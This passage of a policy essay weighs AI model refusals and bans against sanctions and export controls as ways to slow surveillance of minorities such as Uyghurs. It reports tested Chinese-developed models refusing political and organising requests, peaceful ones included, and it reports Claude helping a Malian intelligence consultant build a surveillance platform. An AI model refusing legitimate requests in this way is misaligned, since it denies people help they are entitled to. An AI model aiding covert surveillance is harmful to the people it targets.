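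Whether alternative models refuse depends on who trained them and where the safeguards are. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter in a company's own service affects only that service, whereas a refusal trained into a model is present in every copy. But those refusals may protect the wrong party. Of the ten models they tested, the Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. These models were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even in support of the government. A Uyghur group planning a peaceful march might therefore get less help from such a model than a group planning one in Brazil.

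### What a refusal costs

If an AI model refuses to help, a large state with its own engineers loses very little, especially now that its police can run capable models on their own computers.

Mali's platform suggests that not all states have better alternatives than other users. The intelligence service relied on one consultant, who relied on Claude. If Claude had refused from the start, the service would have needed a team of engineers, a foreign surveillance company or a weaker model. Any of these might have been available, but probably not for the price of a subscription. Help from a chatbot may therefore raise a poor government's chance of success by much more than the 0.1 percentage points in the earlier worked example.

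Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, has seen some users switch to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Klein also thinks that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target. If he is right, an AI model's refusal to help mainly makes surveillance more expensive, and a security service with a small budget may then watch fewer people.

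A small firm is somewhere in between. The security firm could switch to another model within a day, hire a freelancer for a few weeks, or buy a camera system that already includes object search. A headscarf alert is simple enough to build that a refusal would probably only annoy the firm. A product that also recognised faces and kept records across many sites would be harder to finish without good help. A ban that interrupted the firm's other projects might worry it more than one refused request.

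An AI model that refuses everyone who asks probably has the greatest effect on people who work alone with few skills and little money, whatever they intend. A man who wants to harass the women at a local mosque may not know how to install a downloaded model or connect it to a camera, and he might give up without help. A volunteer who wants to count attacks on those women in a local forum may lack the same skills and give up too.

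### Sanctions and export controls

Governments can also act against the companies that make the finished systems. In 2019 the US Department of Commerce restricted access to American technology for Hikvision and several other Chinese surveillance firms, as IPVM recounts. A model provider has to work out what a programmer wants, but the department can look at a company's products, contracts and customers. By 2019 there was plenty of such evidence about Hikvision.

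The measures haven't pushed these companies out of the market. Hikvision and its competitor Uniview, both under American sanctions, remain major suppliers in the four regions that Kondi studied. In 2023, four years after the restrictions began, The China Project reported that Hikvision's Uyghur-tracking cameras used chips from the American company Nvidia.

Sanctions also arrive late. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview had supplied Uyghur-tracking software to the Chinese government and worked on hundreds of projects across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. When IPVM published this, the United States had taken action against Hikvision, Dahua and Tiandy for similar work but not yet against Uniview. A police department avoiding sanctioned suppliers could have bought similar software from Uniview.

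Some American technology reaches Xinjiang without smuggling. *Hardwired Repression* (C4ADS, 2026) describes a 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. The contract called for American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and obedience to the curfew. The chips were less powerful than those covered by the export controls on AI.

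Those controls are aimed at the most powerful AI chips, but recognising a few hundred students at a canteen door or detecting headscarves doesn't take much computing power. A games computer's chip is probably good enough for the security firm's camera, so limits on computing power are a poor tool against this kind of classifier.

Company structures also leave gaps in enforcement. C4ADS found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the same paramilitary organisation, even though its parent company is under US sanctions. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), resellers and distributors can divert the more powerful chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. C4ADS wants chip makers to check where their products end up.

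Export officials face the same problem as a model that receives a harmless piece of code. Servers, storage and general analytics software have many ordinary uses, and American rules have barely restricted them, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*. Equipment and software from Dell, Oracle, Microsoft and other firms have ended up in systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. A ban on all such exports would hurt hospitals and universities as well as police.

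China's own industry is the main limit on how well sanctions can work. It includes the world's largest makers of surveillance equipment, and Chinese distributors, above all the three big telecoms companies, supply most of the projects Kondi examined. Kondi therefore recommends measures against distributors and final users as well as manufacturers. Even these measures would work mainly where a project still depends on foreign parts or a supplier still wants foreign customers.

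### The case for enforcing rules that people can get round

Delaying a surveillance system can help even if the system eventually gets built, but only if someone uses the time, for instance to warn the people it would target or to take the plan to court. The fire at the Amsterdam registry helped partly because civil servants made use of the confusion that followed. ChatGPT's refusal may have delayed the campaign against Takaichi by two weeks, but that apparently helped nobody. Anthropic's ban during the Persian Gulf pilot may have done more, because the later stages hadn't begun.

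Enforcement also produces evidence. The public knows about the Uyghur travel warning proposal because someone asked ChatGPT to write it. Such evidence will become more valuable if police start to disclose less in their tenders.

But stricter refusals may also lead to lost evidence, because a company can't see what a user does after moving to a model on a private computer. ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign, yet the user kept the account and later pasted in reports on the campaign's hashtags and fake accounts, which OpenAI could compare with real posts. An immediate ban might have prevented that comparison. Letting a suspect continue in order to learn more puts other people at risk, though, and the company shouldn't give real help in the meantime. It seems reasonable to refuse the dangerous request, investigate the account and then ban it, provided the investigation doesn't take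 months.

The hardest benefit to measure is the effect on what people consider acceptable. Huawei, Alibaba and Hikvision all tried to distance themselves from Uyghur detection after researchers exposed it, which suggests they expected it to hurt them abroad. A published rule can also discourage such work inside a company. An engineer whose manager asks for a turban alarm can point out that the supplier's terms forbid it and that the company could lose its account. This won't sway a police ministry, but it may be enough to stop an ordinary business where nobody had thought hard about the idea.
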